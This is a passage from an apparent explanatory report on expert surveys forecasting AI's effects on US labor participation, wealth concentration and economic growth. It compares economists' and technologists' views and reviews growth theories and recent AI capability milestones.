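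1. Participation was about 62% in February 2026. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects 55.0% in 2050, a fall of 7 points.
2. Under slow progress, the median economist expects 59.2%, a fall of 2.8 points. The researchers treat this part as the effect of aging and other causes unrelated to AI.
3. The remaining 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall, are then due to AI.
4. The United States has about 270 million civilians aged 16 and over outside institutions. Multiplying by 4.2% gives 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million.

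The calculation assumes that slow AI progress has no effect on participation and that the two scenarios differ only in AI progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways. They also use today's population, which makes the estimate conservative if the population grows.

A person who leaves the labor force has not necessarily lost a job. Some might stop working because AI had made them rich enough to retire. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out people who lose a job and keep looking for another. The economists' median forecast for the unemployment rate in 2050 is 6% under rapid progress and 5% under slow progress. Including this difference in unemployment raises the gap in employment to about 12 million.

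The small sample creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. The 95% confidence interval for the 55.0% forecast runs from 50% to 59%. If the slow forecast stayed at 59.2%, the lower end of that interval would mean about 25 million people and the upper end fewer than 1 million. The weights also matter, since the unweighted rapid forecast of 58% would imply only about 3 million if the slow forecast stayed the same.

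The same calculation gives larger numbers with LEAP's forecasts. The gap between the 2050 forecasts under slow and rapid progress is 5.0 percentage points for its economists, 7.5 for its AI experts and 9.2 for its computer scientists, equivalent to about 14, 20 and 25 million people. The two samples of economists therefore agree on the direction of the gap and roughly on its size, but 10 million is only one of several plausible figures.

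The figure also applies to a scenario that most economists think is unlikely. The companion survey's unconditional forecast for 2050 is only 0.9 percentage points below the slow-scenario forecast, or about 2.4 million people.

### Wealth concentration

LEAP's economists and AI experts agreed most closely on the distribution of wealth, although the AI experts forecast much faster growth. The richest 10% of US households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023. Both groups expected 73% in 2030, and about 75% if AI progress is rapid. For 2050 under rapid progress, both medians were around 80%, while the computer scientists' was almost 85%. The share has stayed between 62.7% and 73.2% since the 1980s, so all three groups expected it to exceed that range if progress is rapid.

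### Later LEAP waves

LEAP asked about growth again in Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In February, the median forecast across all LEAP experts was 5.0% for the United States under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 8.6%. The two questions cover different countries and periods, so the higher figure of 10% is not clear evidence that experts had changed their minds.

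In the same wave, panelists predicted how much money US chatbot users would want, on average, to give up generative AI for a month. The median expert said about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 under rapid progress. Much of that value would not appear in GDP, which counts what people pay for a service but not any benefit beyond the price.

Wave 8, in April and May, provides the clearest sign of changing views. Panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rating among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The institute's summaries of both waves combine all the expert groups, so readers can't tell from them whether economists' views changed as much as technologists'.

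Another result from Wave 8 suggests that the February scenario probabilities may already be too low. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the year-end forecast.

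## Why economists and technologists disagree about the speed of economic change

The average economist in the companion survey gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the group forecast economic growth close to recent rates. Karger and colleagues counted the themes in respondents' written explanations of their forecasts. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

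Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's effect on growth, one of 14 summarized in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), assumes that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a technical breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. If the breakthrough was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the boom would begin in the early 2040s. Slow adoption would then explain a low growth forecast for 2030, but not the median economist's forecast of 4% or less for 2045–2050 in the rapid-progress scenario. It could explain both only if the 20 years start around 2030, with the far more capable systems in that scenario.

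The economists also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centers to hold AI back. Their electricity forecasts suggest they expected these shortages to slow the build-out without halting it. The median economist expected AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2024, and 7.4% if progress is rapid. In LEAP's Wave 4, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

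Some of the other reasons have little to do with AI, such as an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. These would lower growth in every scenario, so they help explain why the forecasts are low but not why rapid AI progress adds so little to them. Regulation can slow AI in particular. In a study by International Monetary Fund economists that Cunningham summarizes, rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30%.

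### Two theories of AI and growth

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known case for a small effect. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem: when a new method makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving. Cunningham lists the inputs, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. AI could affect 20% of the tasks that US workers do.
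2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23).
3. Automation saves 27% of the labor cost of each task, which gives 1.2% (0.046 × 0.27).
4. Labor is only part of the cost of production. Acemoglu's final figure, a gain of at most 0.71% in TFP, implies that it makes up about 57%.

A gain of 0.71% over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the total to 0.53% because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

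The formula can also produce much larger estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into it and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assumed that AI would keep improving. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 language models. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali applied that trend to Acemoglu's framework and got a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year.

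One of Merali's results supports the economists' caution. Larger models produced better work on their own, but people using them did no better than people using smaller models, apparently because they stopped once the work was good enough. The participants used ordinary chatbots with few tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's AI agents, which can complete long tasks without a person at each step.

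In 2023, Philip Trammell, a co-author of the companion survey, and Anton Korinek reviewed models with far larger effects, in which AI automates research as well as production. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to operate them. In a simple version of these models, machines can do the workers' jobs too, so output is Y = A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each one produces. If the economy invests a fixed share *s* of its output in new machines, and they don't wear out, the stock grows at the rate *s* × A. With 20% of output invested and A at 0.3, the economy grows 6% a year, and doubling A doubles growth to 12%.

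If A rises by a steady percentage every year, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If machines also do the research that raises A, more machines speed up research, which makes every machine more productive and pays for still more of them. Growth can then become hyperbolic, with output approaching infinity by a fixed date. No real economy can do that, so a shortage of energy, materials or something else outside the model would have to limit growth.

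The two theories rest on different assumptions about how much work AI can take over and whether that includes research. Acemoglu puts the share at 4.6% of tasks over the next ten years, with no acceleration of research. Trammell and Korinek consider what would follow if AI could take over nearly everything. Karger and colleagues therefore regard the two positions as partly compatible.

Between these extremes, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 80% of work at no cost, people must do the remaining 20%, and the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. Once all workers have moved to the remaining tasks, output is five times as high. The economy grows 8.4% a year if that takes 20 years, and 2.7% a year if it takes 60. Even with a large bottleneck, growth could far exceed the economists' forecasts if firms and workers reorganized quickly.

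### The case from the AI companies

Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicts both the loss of whole classes of jobs and unprecedented new wealth. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as an example of AI chief executives predicting a century of progress within a few years. Amodei's later warning about unemployment also assumes that employers will adopt AI quickly.

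The companies have since published evidence that AI is speeding up their own research, which is the feedback in Trammell and Korinek's models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collects several examples in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

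These figures are good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence that it can speed up work in the rest of the economy. An AI lab can adopt AI more easily than a hospital or a construction firm can, because its staff understand the technology, its work is already digital, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval to change how it writes code.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

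Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." By "economics" he meant AI's current impact, how fast it diffuses, and how easily its work can replace people's.

The 14 estimates in his summary fit this view. Twelve put AI's contribution below three percentage points a year, and the other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work. But each author chose both the AI assumptions and the economic model, so the estimates can't show which choice matters more.

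The companion survey allows a better test because all its respondents forecast the same scenarios. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. This variance measures how widely outcomes would spread if one repeatedly picked a scenario at random, then an economist, then an outcome from the range that economist considers possible. Some of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and some from disagreement among economists. Each of these divides into a part about which scenario will happen and a part about what the economy would do in a given scenario.

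| Share of variance in the economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

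Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about economics. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about the economy accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI. Economists who thought rapid AI progress relatively likely forecast only slightly higher growth than those who didn't. Most of the variance comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement between them.

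One weakness of the method is that the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios to keep the calculation manageable, so disagreement over which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. That disagreement was large, with the middle half of economists putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ little, at 2.0% and 2.6%. A rough calculation suggests that keeping the scenarios separate would reclassify less than 2% of the total variance, but that this would cut the ratio from about 50 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

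Merging also meant that the researchers had to infer each person's forecast for the combined scenario from their rapid and unconditional forecasts. This doesn't work when someone thinks rapid progress is likely and its effects are very uncertain, but gives a narrow unconditional range. The researchers dropped such forecasts. For economists, the share dropped was 11–21%, depending on the question, according to the paper's main text, but 6–16% according to a table in its appendix. Because the inference is more likely to fail for people who think rapid progress is likely, the analysis may have lost some of the people for whom the scenarios mattered most.

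Economists may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. If one economist imagined AI that barely meets the description and another imagined AI that goes far beyond it, their growth forecasts would differ because of the technology, but the method would attribute the difference to economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

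The most important limitation is who took part. Disagreement about AI progress can produce a large variance in growth forecasts only if forecasters expect AI to affect growth a lot. The published shares imply that the economists, on average, expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth by 2030. Two economists whose probabilities of rapid progress differ by 10 points would therefore differ by only 0.1 points in expected growth. If both expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same disagreement would produce 100 times the variance. So the analysis is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but it can't establish why they disagree with Amodei or Altman, who may be imagining more powerful AI than the rapid scenario describes.

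The table below uses LEAP's figures to compare the two professions roughly. It averages each group's median growth forecasts to 2030 across the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, weighted by either the economists' or the computer scientists' median probabilities for those scenarios. The probabilities are rescaled to total 100% because the medians add up to 95% for economists and 91.4% for computer scientists.

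| Growth to 2030, using the growth forecasts of | With economists' probabilities | With computer scientists' probabilities | If rapid progress were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Computer scientists | 3.6% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

Swapping the growth forecasts accounts for the whole gap, while swapping the probabilities changes almost nothing, so on these numbers the two professions disagree about economics. The calculation is only an illustration because, like the similar check on the AI experts' forecasts, it combines medians that can come from different people.

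### Capability forecasts overtaken by events

Since the surveys, AI has reached several milestones much earlier than the panel expected. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2030. According to Patel, AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in 88 hours in the fall of 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

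A forecaster who said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 for this, compared with 0.25 for one who said 50%. A single miss proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the panel has missed in the same direction before. In Wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that this was only five problems out of 15, but the institute had also found experts too cautious about three earlier benchmarks.

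These surprises are a reason to think rapid progress more likely than the panel did in February 2026, although a proof in mathematics doesn't show that AI can fix plumbing, which the rapid scenario includes. They don't bring the professions closer together. If both groups were certain of rapid progress, the calculation above would raise the economists' growth figure by 0.3 points and the computer scientists' by 1.5, widening the gap between them from 0.8 points to 2.0. To forecast much faster growth, economists would have to change their minds about how capable AI affects an economy, and a mathematical proof gives them little reason to do so.

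### The debate in late 2026

Kapoor and colleagues, who are starting a research organization to study what slows AI's effects, hold a position close to the economists'. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organizations set. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to reduce such delays and learn what would make testing faster. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

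They also doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to research in general. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they first tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. A lab can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why it works, so persistence and wide knowledge help a lot.

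In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects the idea that current models could automate all white-collar work, because these models lack basic abilities to learn. His forecast therefore depends on automated AI research producing systems with those abilities.

Researchers who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about that step too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computer chips, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Their dispute is about AI, which is consistent with Cunningham's argument, whereas Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Patel about both AI and its consequences.

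Even Erdil's timetable is fast by the economists' standards. His median date for full automation is 2040, five years before the start of the period in which LEAP's median economist expects 3% annual growth. He was also the lead author of the model behind the 30-point estimate in Cunningham's summary. But he said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, because he thought growth of that kind would take longer and he was uncertain about the model.
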